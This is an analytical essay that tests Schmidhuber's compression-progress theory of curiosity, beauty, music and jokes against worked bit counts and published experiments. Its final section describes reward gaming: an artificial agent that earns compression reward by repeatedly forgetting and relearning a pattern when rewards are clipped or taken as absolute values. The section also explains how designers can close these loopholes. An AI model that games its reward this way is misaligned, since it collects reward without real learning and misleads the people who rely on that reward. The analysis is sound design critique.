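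Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, showed 40 young adults the same 40 photographs of buildings twice. Half were ordinary photographs, and the rest were made by superimposing nine exposures, which made the buildings hard to recognise. Participants called the ordinary photographs beautiful more often, and the proportion of "beautiful" answers did not change significantly on the second viewing. A brain signal associated with sustained attention was weaker the second time for the ordinary photographs, but did not change significantly for the superimposed ones. Schmidhuber could read this as fading interest in pictures that viewers had already understood, while their beauty stayed the same. But participants saw each picture only twice, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure what they had learned.

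The dance study *Aesthetic evaluation of body movements shaped by embodied and arts experience* comes closer. It compares ratings of movement sequences from before and after the participants learned a choreography. The ratings were similar beforehand, but afterwards participants enjoyed the movements they had learned more than the others, by an estimated 7.9 points (confidence interval 4.7 to 11.2). People who can perform a movement can presumably predict it better, so the result fits a rise in subjective beauty. But pride or familiarity would explain it just as well, and familiarity ratings rose far more than enjoyment ratings. The study also didn't measure code length, and with ratings only from before and after, it can't show whether enjoyment was greatest while the participants were learning fastest.

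The circle drawing would make a better test. Researchers could explain its construction one step at a time, and after each step ask viewers how beautiful and how interesting they find it. They could also cover part of the drawing and see how accurately viewers fill in the missing arcs. If Schmidhuber is right, the beauty ratings should rise and stay high. Interest should peak while accuracy is improving fastest, and disappear once viewers can complete the drawing without help.

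## Do discovery, music and jokes work by compression progress?

A viewer who works out the rule behind the circle drawing has made a small discovery, though Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings of bits. His main example is a law of physics. He thinks that getting to know a song or getting a joke involves the same process on a smaller scale, so one kind of reward should explain the pleasure of discovery, music and jokes.

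### A law as a short record of many readings

Suppose an agent drops a ball and records its height at 1,000 regular intervals, using 20 bits per reading, or 20,000 bits in total. The agent then finds a 200-bit formula that predicts the height from the time. Air resistance and measurement errors make the predictions slightly wrong, so the agent still needs 5 bits per reading to store the deviation. The record now takes 200 + 5,000 = 5,200 bits, and the agent's reward is the 14,800 bits saved.

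The reward depends heavily on how much data the agent has when it finds the law:

| Readings on record | Code length without the law | Code length with the law | Reward for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 bits | 250 bits | none |
| 100 | 2,000 bits | 700 bits | 1,300 bits |
| 1,000 | 20,000 bits | 5,200 bits | 14,800 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 bits | 5,000,200 bits | 14,999,800 bits |

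A correction for air resistance can also earn a reward. If it takes 60 bits to encode and reduces each deviation from 5 bits to 4, it saves a net 940 bits over the thousand readings.

Schmidhuber describes all of physics as a search for compression progress. If a program could compute the history of the universe, the shortest such program would be the universe's simplest explanation. Nobody has a general method for finding it, so physicists study a small part of the world at a time and look for a law that compresses their observations more than the best known law does. He thinks artists do much the same, except that a scientist can write down the new regularity, while someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without knowing which memories have become easier to compress.

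Some computer programs already use code length to search for laws. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira tried every formula up to a certain size and ranked them by the length of the code needed to record each formula and its errors on the data. On measurements of the expansion of the universe, dozens of formulas beat the equation that cosmologists use. Cosmologists still have good reason to keep their equation, because it follows from general relativity, which explains much else. This supports Schmidhuber's view that a compressor must be tested on the whole record, since the shortest code for one set of measurements may be useless for the rest.

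### Did relativity save enough bits?

Schmidhuber credits general relativity with saving bits on the deviations from Newton's predictions, but there were few such deviations in 1915. The best known was in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer could have kept Newton's theory and added the 43 as a correction, using six bits for the number and perhaps another fifty to state what it corrects. Relativity could therefore save only about 56 bits on Mercury's orbit compared with the corrected theory, and Einstein's equations may well take more than 56 extra bits to write down.

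Schmidhuber thinks a brain could store 100,000 bits per second. If an agent recorded ordinary vision at that rate and learned to compress one hour of it by an extra 1%, perhaps by noticing that the wallpaper repeats, it would save 3.6 million bits. That is over 200 times its reward for the law of falling bodies.

Relativity has also succeeded on later data, such as the bending of starlight, gravitational waves and the clocks on navigation satellites. This is a good account of why the theory matters, but Schmidhuber's reward doesn't count that later success. An agent that finds the law of falling bodies after 100 readings earns 1,300 bits. It then encodes each of the next 900 readings in 5 bits on arrival, so it earns nothing more for them. A slower agent that needs all 1,000 readings to find the same law earns 14,800 bits. Schmidhuber could instead count the bits that a law will save over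 the agent's whole future, compared with the old compressor, but that would be a different reward from the one he defines.

Another reply appeals to unification. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher emphasized deriving many facts from the same few patterns of argument. Relativity does well by either standard. In Newton's theory it is a coincidence that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and relativity removes the coincidence.

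Both philosophers' ideas are close to compression, but they imply a different ranking of discoveries. Stating that inertial and gravitational mass are equal takes very few bits, so a theory that makes the statement unnecessary saves very few. Schmidhuber's formula gives equal weight to a bit saved in the laws and a bit saved in the readings, and there are vastly more readings. Compression progress explains well why a law is better than a table of numbers, but it is a poor guide to which laws are important.

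### What a listener could learn from Schönberg

Schmidhuber expects listeners to avoid both songs they know too well and songs whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange. They should prefer a song unfamiliar enough to contain some surprises but familiar enough for them to pick up its patterns quickly. He doesn't say how long this preference will last. His example of an overfamiliar song is one the listener has just heard ten times in a row in the 2009 version of the example, twenty times in the 2010 version, and fifty times in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity Explains Science, Art, Music, Humor*.

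The preference should also depend on what the listener already knows. Schmidhuber's example is Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which is less popular than many pop songs. In a strict twelve-tone piece, the composer arranges the twelve notes of the octave in a row and builds the piece from that row, which may start on any note and run forwards, backwards, upside down or both. Twelve freely chosen notes take about 43 bits. If no note may repeat, they take about 29. After that, each new statement of the row is one of 48 versions, so it takes only 5.6 bits. (These figures leave out rhythm and the choice of octave.)

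Twelve-tone music has a short code, but only a listener who can hear the row can use it. Schmidhuber says that people who have studied this music tend to appreciate Schönberg more, as the theory predicts. He gives no figures, though, and people who already like such music are more likely to study it. The same doubt applies to *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* (Witek, Matthews and colleagues), since musicians differ from other people in more than their training.

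### Surprise in melodies and chords

Experiments on musical expectation use programs that learn from existing music and then predict each note or chord. A note's surprise is its code length under the program. The uncertainty just before the note is the average surprise of the possible next notes, weighted by the probability the program gives each one.

Gold, Pearce and colleagues, in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019), trained such a program on 903 folk songs and chorales. They then played 55 melodies of about 30 seconds each to 43 people, who rated how much they liked them. Among melodies that people didn't recognise, liking was highest at intermediate levels of both surprise and uncertainty, a pattern known as an inverted U. A review of 57 earlier studies had found this pattern in only 15, perhaps because researchers measured complexity in so many different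 ways.

The curve was statistically reliable but shallow. In an analysis that allowed for differences between listeners, a straight line, with liking falling as surprise rose, accounted for 25.3% of the variation in ratings. Adding the curve raised this to 26.3%. For uncertainty, the models with and without the curve both accounted for 19.1%.

An inverted U also doesn't show that listeners learned anything. They might simply like a moderate amount of surprise. The program that Gold and colleagues used does learn during each melody, so they could have run it on the opening bars again after the melody ended and counted how many fewer bits it needed to encode them. That would have been much closer to Schmidhuber's theory than the averages they used.

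Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and surprise jointly predict musical pleasure*, studied chords instead. Their program analysed 80,000 chords from American hit songs. *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2019) gives the number of songs as 745. Listeners heard the chord progressions without lyrics or melody, so that they wouldn't recognise the songs and enjoy the memories. They gave high ratings to surprising chords when they had been fairly sure what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they had been unsure.

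For example, suppose there are eight possible chords. If a listener gives one of them a probability of 0.93 and each of the others 0.01, the uncertainty is only 0.56 bits, but any of the other seven has a surprise of 6.6 bits. If the listener gives one chord 0.3 and each of the others 0.1, the uncertainty is 2.8 bits, and the likeliest chord has a surprise of only 1.7 bits. Listeners tended to enjoy both an unlikely chord in the first case and the likeliest chord in the second.

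Compression progress can explain pleasure in the confirmation, because a correct guess makes a hesitant predictor more confident, and the next such chord then takes fewer bits to encode. Pleasure in the shock is harder to explain. When the coin learner saw a tail after ten heads, its beliefs shifted a great deal but it compressed the record less well. Unless the listener finds a pattern that makes the odd chord fit, pleasure in the shock looks more like a reward for information gain. Cheung (2023) describes a related view, in which a prediction error counts for more when the listener was confident and serves as a reward for continuing to learn. The error is rewarded because it may lead to learning, whereas Schmidhuber's theory gives the reward only after the learning has happened.

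### Do the follow-ups show learning?

In *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 24 people while they listened to and rated 50 melodies. The same two combinations of surprise and uncertainty received the highest ratings. Activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain's reward system, varied with the combination of surprise and uncertainty, whereas Cheung and colleagues had found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, reflected only uncertainty.

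Gold and colleagues take their result as support for the idea that learning about music is a pleasure in itself. Their 2019 experiment only partly showed the same preferences, although they say that it did show them. The interaction between surprise and uncertainty narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and among the melodies with low uncertainty, listeners liked the most surprising ones least. One explanation is that hearing a single odd chord in a predictable song differs from hearing half a minute of odd notes.

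*The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* looked at learning more directly. Participants first listened to melodies from an artificial musical grammar, so the researchers knew what they'd had the chance to learn. Afterwards, participants found endings of intermediate probability the most pleasant. More creative participants shared this preference, while less creative ones preferred more probable endings. But participants rated the endings after the training, so the ratings can't show whether pleasure was greatest while people were learning fastest.

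*Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning* raises the possibility that people learn more from music because they enjoy it, rather than enjoying it because they learn. Non-musicians learned their favourite melodies better than others, even when those melodies were unpredictable. A more recent experiment, *Musical expectations modulate declarative memory formation*, found that errors in predicting the music were associated with how well people later recognised pictures they had seen while listening. Musical surprise may therefore affect learning in general, but that wouldn't mean the pleasure comes from learning.

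### Why do people replay the songs they love?

If the reward comes from learning a song's patterns, it should fade as the song becomes familiar, and fade first for simple songs, which leave less to learn. In their second 2019 experiment, Gold and colleagues played 12 melodies seven times each to 27 people. Liking fell with repetition, but it didn't fall more for the simple melodies than for the complex ones. With only 12 melodies, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

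Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, got the opposite result for repetition. They chose 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts in popular styles, which professional musicians had sorted into four levels of complexity. Fifteen people listened to all of them about once a day for four weeks, mostly while doing other things such as cooking or driving. Liking rose over the 28 hearings at every level of complexity, and it rose as much for the simplest music as for the most complex. The listeners were unusually interested in music, and the excerpts came from the researchers' own record collections, so the result may not hold for other listeners or other music.

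Different conditions explain part of the disagreement. Hearing a bare flute melody seven times in one sitting is much more tedious than hearing a full band once a day. Attention may also matter. Madison and Schiölde cite an earlier experiment in which liking kept rising for up to 32 hearings when the music was in the background but eventually fell when people concentrated on it. Hargreaves (1984) noted that, over longer periods, many chart songs gain popularity with repeated playing, peak and then quickly decline.

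Schmidhuber could treat the rising ratings as ratings of beauty, but in his theory beauty alone gives people no more reason to replay a song than to keep looking at a favourite picture. He could also argue that a recording contains far more than its tune, so a listener may still be learning the bass line at the twentieth hearing. This is plausible for a symphony but less so for a simple song that someone has sung for thirty years, and he would have to explain its appeal by memories, company or some other external reward.

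### How a punch line saves bits

In Schmidhuber's example of a joke, the "Four Big F's" that drive all living things are feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. After three words that begin with F, the reader expects a fourth, so "mating" is a surprise and takes extra bits to encode. The reader then sees that it replaces a ruder word that does begin with F. The ending now fits the pattern, so the compressor needs fewer bits to encode the whole sentence.

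Suppose the reader gives "mating" a probability of 1/1,024, so the word takes 10 bits to encode. Once the reader sees the substitution, the probability is 1/4 and the word takes 2 bits. If noting the substitution takes 5 bits, the joke saves 3 bits. A random word at the end would also surprise the reader, but the reader would find no pattern in it and save nothing. This explains why nonsense usually isn't funny, and why a joke is less funny the second time.

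Three bits is a very small saving to explain a laugh, given that the law of falling bodies saves 14,800. Schmidhuber might reply that the rate of saving matters. The joke saves its bits within a second, while discovering the law may take a week, an average of only about 0.02 bits per second if progress is even. But some discoveries come suddenly, and by this reasoning a physicist who sees the law all at once should laugh thousands of times as hard as the reader of the joke.

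Schmidhuber is unfair to earlier theories of humour, such as Victor Raskin's of 1985, when he says they focus on surprise and leave out the discovery of a new pattern. Raskin required a joke to fit two opposed interpretations, so a random ending wouldn't qualify. In the incongruity-resolution theories that psychologists developed in the 1970s, the listener first notices that the punch line doesn't fit and then finds a rule that makes it fit. Schmidhuber adds a way to measure that second step in bits.

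But the measure doesn't distinguish what is funny from what isn't. The "three R's" taught in school are reading, writing and arithmetic, two of which don't begin with R. A child who works out that the name goes by sound has saved a few bits, much as the reader of the "Four Big F's" does. The child may be pleased but probably won't laugh. The obvious difference is that one of the missing words in the "Four Big F's" is obscene, but obscenity as such doesn't affect the number of bits saved.

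### Why solved puzzles are seldom funny

An anagram shows the difficulty more clearly. Seven different letters in a meaningless order take about 33 bits to encode. Once the solver recognises them as a scrambled word from a vocabulary of 30,000, they take about 15 bits for the word and 12 for the order of its letters. The solution therefore saves about 6 bits, twice as many as the joke, and comes just as suddenly, but hardly anyone laughs at it.

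Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams offer an explanation in *Inside Jokes* (2011). They also regard amusement as a reward for mental work, but specifically for discovering that an unnoticed assumption is false. The reader of the "Four Big F's" had assumed that the last word would begin with F, whereas the anagram solver made no such assumption and knew all along that the answer was missing. A riddle can be funny when its wording first leads the listener to a wrong assumption.

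The two theories are compatible. Saved bits might explain why both puzzles and jokes are satisfying, and the false assumption might explain why only the jokes are funny. Schmidhuber doesn't make this distinction. He compares the laughter at a good joke with two grins that came from making progress, without any joke. One was his own, which he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle three balls, first for one second, then for two, then for four. The other was his daughter's when she first stood up.

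## Do people seek out what they are learning fastest?

In 2009 Schmidhuber proposed an experiment to test his theory. People would try to predict events in sequences with patterns of varying complexity, and would rate how rewarding they found their own improvement. If he is right, the ratings should peak when predictions are improving fastest and fall to zero once the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving. He thought such experiments should be easy to devise, and he wanted to combine them with brain scans to find where the reward originates.

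Psychologists have since run many experiments on curiosity, but most record where people look or which task they choose, without asking for ratings as people learn. Looking and choosing are reasonable evidence of what people find rewarding. The bigger difficulty is that another hypothesis predicts much the same behaviour.

### Two explanations of one curve

In 1960 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that people prefer a moderate amount of novelty, complexity and surprise, because it arouses them to a comfortable degree. On this view, interest rises with complexity up to a point and then falls. Researchers have found this inverted U shape in ratings of melodies.

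The learning-progress hypothesis also predicts an inverted U, so the curve alone can't show whether people want medium difficulty or the improvement that usually comes with it.

To separate a preference for medium complexity from a preference for learning, an experimenter has to keep the difficulty the same and vary how much there is to learn. A coin that lands heads three times out of four takes 0.81 bits per flip to encode, however long anyone watches it. A sequence that follows a half-learned rule may also take 0.81 bits per symbol now, but almost none an hour later. Someone who likes medium complexity should stay with either, while someone who likes learning should leave the coin soon after working out its bias and stay with the sequence until they have mastered the rule. The experimenter also has to track each person's learning, because the same rule may be new to one participant and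 obvious to another.

### When infants look away

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven or eight months a series of animated boxes. The front of each box rose and fell repeatedly, revealing either a toy or an empty box, and the probability of a toy ranged from 0 to 1 across the boxes. Each animation ran until the infant had looked away for a second. A computer model that learned from the same events calculated how surprising each event was.

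Infants were least likely to look away when an event had a surprise of about 1.25 bits, meaning the model had given it a probability of about 0.42. They looked away more often when an event was very predictable or very surprising. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was clearer when Kidd and colleagues showed another 30 infants three boxes at a time. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2022) found the same preference in monkeys that received no reward for looking.

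With only two possible events, the model of Kidd and colleagues is the coin learner that uses Laplace's rule. That makes it possible to work out what other kinds of reward would have predicted. The table gives the values in bits, with the bits saved calculated as they were for the coin:

| What the infant sees on the eleventh reveal | Surprise | Information gain | Bits saved on the whole record |
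|---|---|---|---|
| A toy, after ten toys | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| A toy, after four toys and six empty boxes | 1.26 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| An empty box, after ten toys | 3.58 | 0.55 | −0.27 |

The infants tended to keep watching during events like the one in the middle row. They should have been most likely to keep watching at the sudden empty box if information gain held their attention, or at the eleventh toy in a row if saved bits held it. Neither reward, calculated for these single events, reproduces the infants' curve.

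This doesn't refute either account, because infants may respond to what they expect to learn from the next few events, and may learn more slowly than the model. But the result is evidence that infants prefer medium surprise, and people often cite it as if it were evidence for learning progress.

The shift described in the title of a 2022 study, *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience*, would fit both learning progress and a constant preference for 1.25 bits of surprise. Learning progress predicts it because there is less left to learn from simpler structures. But familiar structures also become less surprising, so a learner who always preferred 1.25 bits would have to move on to more complex ones too.

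### A grammar worth listening to

Gerken, Balcomb and Minton (2011), in *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain'*, varied what infants could learn while keeping the material similar. They played lists of Russian words to 30 infants aged about 17 months. Feminine words took the endings *-oj* and *-u*, and masculine words took *-ya* and *-yem*. In one list, half the feminine stems also ended in *k* and half the masculine stems in *tel*. The other list had the same endings but lacked these extra clues.

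Both lists follow a rule, so a good enough compressor could shorten either. But earlier experiments had shown that infants and adults learn the rule only when they have the clues. Infants listened to the list with clues for an average of 150 seconds before losing interest, and to the other for 84 seconds. This fits Schmidhuber's theory, in which a pattern the observer can't find is no more interesting than noise.

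The infants may have just liked the repeated sounds of *k* and *tel*. To check, Gerken and colleagues tested another 30 infants with a list in which the two genders had swapped endings, and with a mixture of the original and swapped lists. In the mixture, any stem could take any ending, so there was no rule to find. Infants listened to the swapped list for 115 seconds and to the mixture for 64 seconds.

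In an earlier experiment, infants needed about 150 seconds of exposure to learn the original rule. The infants in this experiment chose to listen for nearly the same time on average, so they may have stopped when they had learned the rule, as the theory predicts. But these were different infants, and their individual listening times varied widely (a standard deviation of 63 seconds).

Gerken and colleagues also looked for signs that the infants were making discoveries as they listened. Over the first eight trials, listening time rose from one trial to the next about 3.5 times per infant for the learnable lists and 3.0 times for the others. The researchers suggest that the infants kept finding small patterns. The difference was statistically significant, but half an extra rise per infant is weak evidence for this explanation.

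The experiments come close to the design suggested by the coin and the half-learned rule, but a list with a rule is also more predictable than one without, at least to an infant who has begun to learn the rule. Infants might have preferred that level of predictability rather than the learning. Gerken and colleagues didn't test what these infants had learned, so they couldn't compare listening with progress. In the second experiment, they also excluded 23 infants who became upset before finishing, and the mixture contained twice as many words as the list it was compared with.

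A pattern doesn't always attract attention. *No evidence for an attentional bias towards implicit temporal regularities* (2019) reports that stimuli with regular timing drew no extra attention. Schmidhuber could answer that people learn regular timing so easily that they soon have nothing more to learn from it.

### Surprise that changes beliefs

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measured information gain on a much shorter timescale. Eight adults watched clips of street scenes, television and video games while a camera tracked their eyes. A program simulated 72 kinds of visual detector, for features such as colour and motion, and calculated how much each new frame changed the detectors' probability estimates for each part of the picture.

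Of 10,192 jumps of the eye, 72% landed on places more surprising than average. When all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. Information gain predicted gaze almost 20% better than the next-best measure, which was how much features stood out from their surroundings, and 60% better than the variety of pixel values in each patch. A light that keeps blinking continues to stand out, but it produces information gain only briefly.

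Schmidhuber counts Itti and Baldi's result as a success for the 1995 version of his theory. It shows that information gain predicts where people look better than raw unpredictability does. But Itti and Baldi say that their measure leaves out the viewers' higher-level beliefs. The learning takes place in simulated detectors that adapt within moments. Nobody asked the viewers whether they enjoyed anything, and looking at something doesn't show that it is rewarding, since people also turn towards a slamming door.

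*Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"* tested whether children's pupils, which widen with surprise, responded to the unpredictability of an outcome or to the change in the children's beliefs as they learned how objects displace water. Among the 75 children who started with a wrong theory, pupil size did not correlate significantly with either unpredictability or belief change (r = 0.036, p = 0.08 for belief change). A link with belief change emerged only when the researchers narrowed the analysis further. It appeared after children had made an explicit prediction, as the study's subtitle indicates.

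In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues tested whether information gain guides infants' attention. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Eight-month-olds watched a shape disappear from the centre of a screen and reappear in one of four places. In each sequence, one place was the most likely, with a probability of 100%, 80% or 60%. Infants looked longer when an event was more informative, and tended to look away when the sequence had stopped being informative. Surprise and predictability also affected their looking, but less.

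This is better evidence for learning than the boxes provide, because the analysis included both surprise and information gain. But information gain here means the relative entropy between a model's successive predictions, as *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* sets out. It measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they improved.

Suppose the shape appears in the top left corner 80% of the time and has appeared there in all eight trials so far. The model gives that corner a probability of 75%. If the shape appears there again, the probability rises to 77%, closer to the true 80%, for an information gain of 0.0014 bits. If it appears elsewhere, the probability falls to 69%, further from the truth, for a gain of 0.038 bits. The misleading event produces about 26 times as much information gain as the helpful one. An infant who looks longer at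 the misleading event is responding to a change in its estimates, which Schmidhuber's theory would reward only if the change shortened the record.

De Boer and colleagues followed up 60 of these infants at three and a half. Those whose looking had depended more on information gain tended to have higher IQ scores. This association isn't evidence about what the infants found rewarding, and the analysis departed from the preregistered plan in three ways, including the choice of looking measure.

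### Monsters with unpredictable tastes

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test in adults. In an online game, 382 people guessed which of two foods a monster would like, and found out immediately whether they were right. There were four families of monsters. In three families, the monsters' appearance determined their tastes, by rules of increasing difficulty, and in the fourth their tastes were random. After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, participants made 250 more for families of their choice.

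About half of them had instructions to learn as much as possible for a test at the end. The rest could choose freely. They divided their time as follows:

| Family | What determines the food | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | The only feature that varies | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Easy | One of two features that vary | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hard | Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
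| Random | Nothing | 36.9% | 23.4% |

These averages are awkward for the theory. People who were trying to learn spent more time on the unlearnable family than on any other, about 92 of their 250 guesses. People with no goal spent a third of their time on the easiest family, where there was least to learn. (They received one dollar for a session of up to an hour, so some may just have wanted to finish.)

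Ten and colleagues found evidence for learning progress in the order of the choices. They modelled the appeal of each family i at each moment t as

U(i, t) = w_PC · PC(i, t) + w_LP · LP(i, t)

PC is the participant's score on the last 15 guesses for that family, and LP is the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The weights w_PC and w_LP differ from person to person. For 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others, a model with both terms fit their choices better than a model with either term alone, even after a penalty for the extra weight.

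So recent improvement helps to predict what people do next, but its average weight was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, on a normalised scale where weights could be positive or negative. The standard deviation was much larger, at about 0.64, which suggests that many participants tended to avoid the families on which they were improving.

The measure is also very noisy. A person who guesses at random will be right half the time, but if their 15 guesses are split into seven and eight, the accuracy of the two parts will typically differ by about 26 percentage points through luck alone, as much as in a real improvement from 50% to 76%. Participants may have judged their own progress more accurately than the formula measures it, in which case the true weights could be larger.

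Ten and colleagues also compared people whose choices depended mainly on progress with people who mainly sought low scores. Of the progress-seekers, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the others, who spent more time on the random one. A reward for progress should help in this way. But progress depended on the participants' own performance, so anyone who happened to be good at the hard family would also have had more progress to follow there. An experiment that secretly controlled how fast people improved could settle the direction of cause and effect.

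### Do other experiments agree?

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore several environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences. The faster people were learning in an environment, the more likely they were to stay. When they moved on, they tended to choose an environment where they could expect to learn quickly, or one that looked new.

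Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, got a similar result from 102 four-year-olds looking for hidden characters in a touchscreen game. Children who cared more about progress also learned better. Both experiments separate staying with a task from choosing the next one, which is useful because only choosing requires a forecast of progress.

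Researchers still disagree about how to calculate learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that a learner should also return to tasks at which it is getting worse, as the MAGELLAN agent does. Schmidhuber's subtraction would penalise the learner for getting worse. Chartouny and colleagues say new experiments are needed to distinguish these versions. A suitable experiment might change a rule after people had learned it. If their interest revived while their predictions were still getting worse, the absolute value of progress would describe their behaviour better.

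### What else could explain curiosity?

Novelty can explain why people try something before they have made any progress on it. It can't explain why Gerken's infants listened longer to one list of unfamiliar words than to another, or why people stay in an environment that is becoming familiar while they are still learning there.

A person might instead judge tasks by competence, meaning how well they are doing now. This explains the time that Ten's participants spent on the random family, since a low score looks like room for improvement. But people who only sought out low scores would never leave it. In that experiment, it seems that low scores drew people away from tasks they could already do, and that a lack of progress led some of them to leave tasks they couldn't learn.

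Uncertainty reduction is a closer rival. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* (2018) uses it to model where people look when they search a scene. Before an observation, the expected information gain equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so the two accounts predict the same choices for someone who plans only one step ahead. After the observation, the two quantities can differ. A tail after ten heads brings a large information gain but leaves the coin learner less certain of the bias. Experiments that record only choices will therefore have trouble distinguishing the two accounts.

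According to George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, people become curious when they notice something particular that they don't know, such as the answer to a trivia question. The theory fits questions with one-word answers, where there is no learning curve to follow. Other psychologists add that people must expect to learn the answer or feel close to knowing it.

If curiosity depended on the expected rate of learning, people should be less curious about answers they expect to take longer to reach. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports in its subtitle that expected effort does not affect curiosity. This counts against the idea that the feeling of curiosity tracks progress per minute. It is less of a problem for the idea that people feel equally curious about two questions and then choose the one they can answer sooner.

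Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths proposed in 2020 that curiosity serves to make knowledge more useful, so people should explore whatever will most increase the expected value of what they know. Suppose each encounter with a thing teaches half as much as the one before. If everything is equally likely to matter later, the best thing to explore is always the one encountered least. But if a thing's chance of mattering later is proportional to how often it has turned up, the value of another encounter after n earlier ones is proportional to n/2^n. That is 0 for something never seen, 0.5 after one or two encounters, and 0.25 after four. The same principle predicts a preference for novelty in the first environment and an inverted-U relationship between familiarity and curiosity in the second.

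This explains why experiments disagree about novelty and complexity. It explains curiosity about the monsters less well, because nobody expects to need to know a cartoon monster's favourite food, though people may be applying a habit that is useful elsewhere. Schmidhuber's reward, by contrast, counts a saved bit equally whether or not the knowledge will ever be useful, so it can't explain why people care more about some facts than about others that are equally learnable.

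### Has anyone counted the bits?

Kidd and colleagues, Itti and Baldi, and the experiments on infants' information gain all report quantities that can be expressed in bits, but they calculate them for a computer model given the same events the viewer sees. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* presents a model that is closer to the viewer because it uses a neural network to process the images themselves. Researchers can use it to compare surprise, information gain and expected information gain as explanations of looking time. It still calculates what an ideal learner would gain, which may not be what an infant learned.

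Ten and colleagues measured people's progress by the change in how often they guessed correctly, not by the change in code length. The two measures can rank the same improvements differently. If people's confidence matches their accuracy, going from 50% to 60% correct saves only 0.03 bits per guess, while going from 90% to 100% saves 0.47, about sixteen times as much, though both are ten-point gains in accuracy. A person who is always right but whose confidence rises from 70% to 99% saves half a bit per guess without any gain in accuracy.

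These experiments therefore support a weaker claim than Schmidhuber's, that some people are sometimes drawn to activities at which they are improving. They provide no evidence that the brain measures improvement in bits saved, or that it tests old and new predictors on the same history.

The brain evidence is no more specific. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026) summarises research in which the prospect of new knowledge activated dopamine circuits much as other rewards do. That shows people value information, but the activity came before they had learned anything. Schmidhuber's theory requires a signal that follows learning and grows with the size of the improvement.

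His 2009 experiment would still be worth running, with a few additions. Ten and colleagues suggest asking participants how probable they think each outcome is, which would give a code length for every guess. Researchers could then show some of the early monsters again, without feedback, and measure how many fewer bits they now take. They could also have people improve from 50% to 60% accuracy on one task and from 90% to 100% on another, then ask which is more fun. If enjoyment depends on gains in accuracy, the two tasks should be about equally fun, but if it depends on bits saved, people should clearly prefer the one they have nearly mastered. These tests would still leave out the length of the rule in the participant's head, which nobody knows how to measure.

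## Can an agent collect the reward without learning anything worth knowing?

Nobody can measure the length of a rule in a person's head, but an artificial agent calculates its own code length, and its controller learns whatever behaviour increases the resulting reward. That behaviour may produce useful learning, but the controller may also exploit an error in how the designer adds up the bits saved, or save enormous numbers of bits on data that nobody cares about. A designer can correct the errors without changing the theory, but the worthless savings are a deeper problem because they satisfy Schmidhuber's formula exactly.

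### Forgetting and relearning

Suppose the agent's record stays fixed, and its code length after successive rounds of learning is c0, c1, c2 and so on up to cT. Each reward is the difference between two neighbours, so the total is

(c0 − c1) + (c1 − c2) + … + (c(T−1) − cT) = c0 − cT

The total reward is a telescoping sum, in which everything between the first and last terms cancels, so an agent that forgets a pattern worth 100 bits and then relearns it earns no net reward. If the agent gives less weight to later rewards, it ends with a slight net loss, because the loss comes before the gain.

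If the designer replaces negative rewards with zero, perhaps to avoid punishing the agent for an unlucky update, the agent receives 100 bits each time it repeats the same cycle. After a thousand cycles it has received 100,000 bits, and its compressor is exactly as good as when it started. A reward equal to the absolute value of the change would be worse, since the agent would receive 100 bits for forgetting and another 100 for relearning. MAGELLAN uses an absolute value only to decide which goals the agent should practise, not to reward its actions.

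An engineer can safely avoid negative rewards by comparing each new compressor with the best one so far, as Ngo, Schmidhuber and Ring did in 2011.

Each comparison also has to start where the previous one ended. If the agent tests its compressor only before and after each round of learning, and the compressor can get worse between rounds, the agent can earn reward for recovering without having lost any for the decline. All these are faults of implementation, and an agent that followed Schmidhuber's formula exactly would have none of them.

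### A ceiling that rises with the data

Kolmogorov complexity limits what an agent can earn from a fixed record. A code from which a decoder can rebuild the record D amounts to a program that outputs D. If the agent counts the length of its compressor, its code length therefore can't fall below K(D), apart from a constant that depends on the programming language:

total reward = c0 − cT ≤ c0 − K(D) + constant

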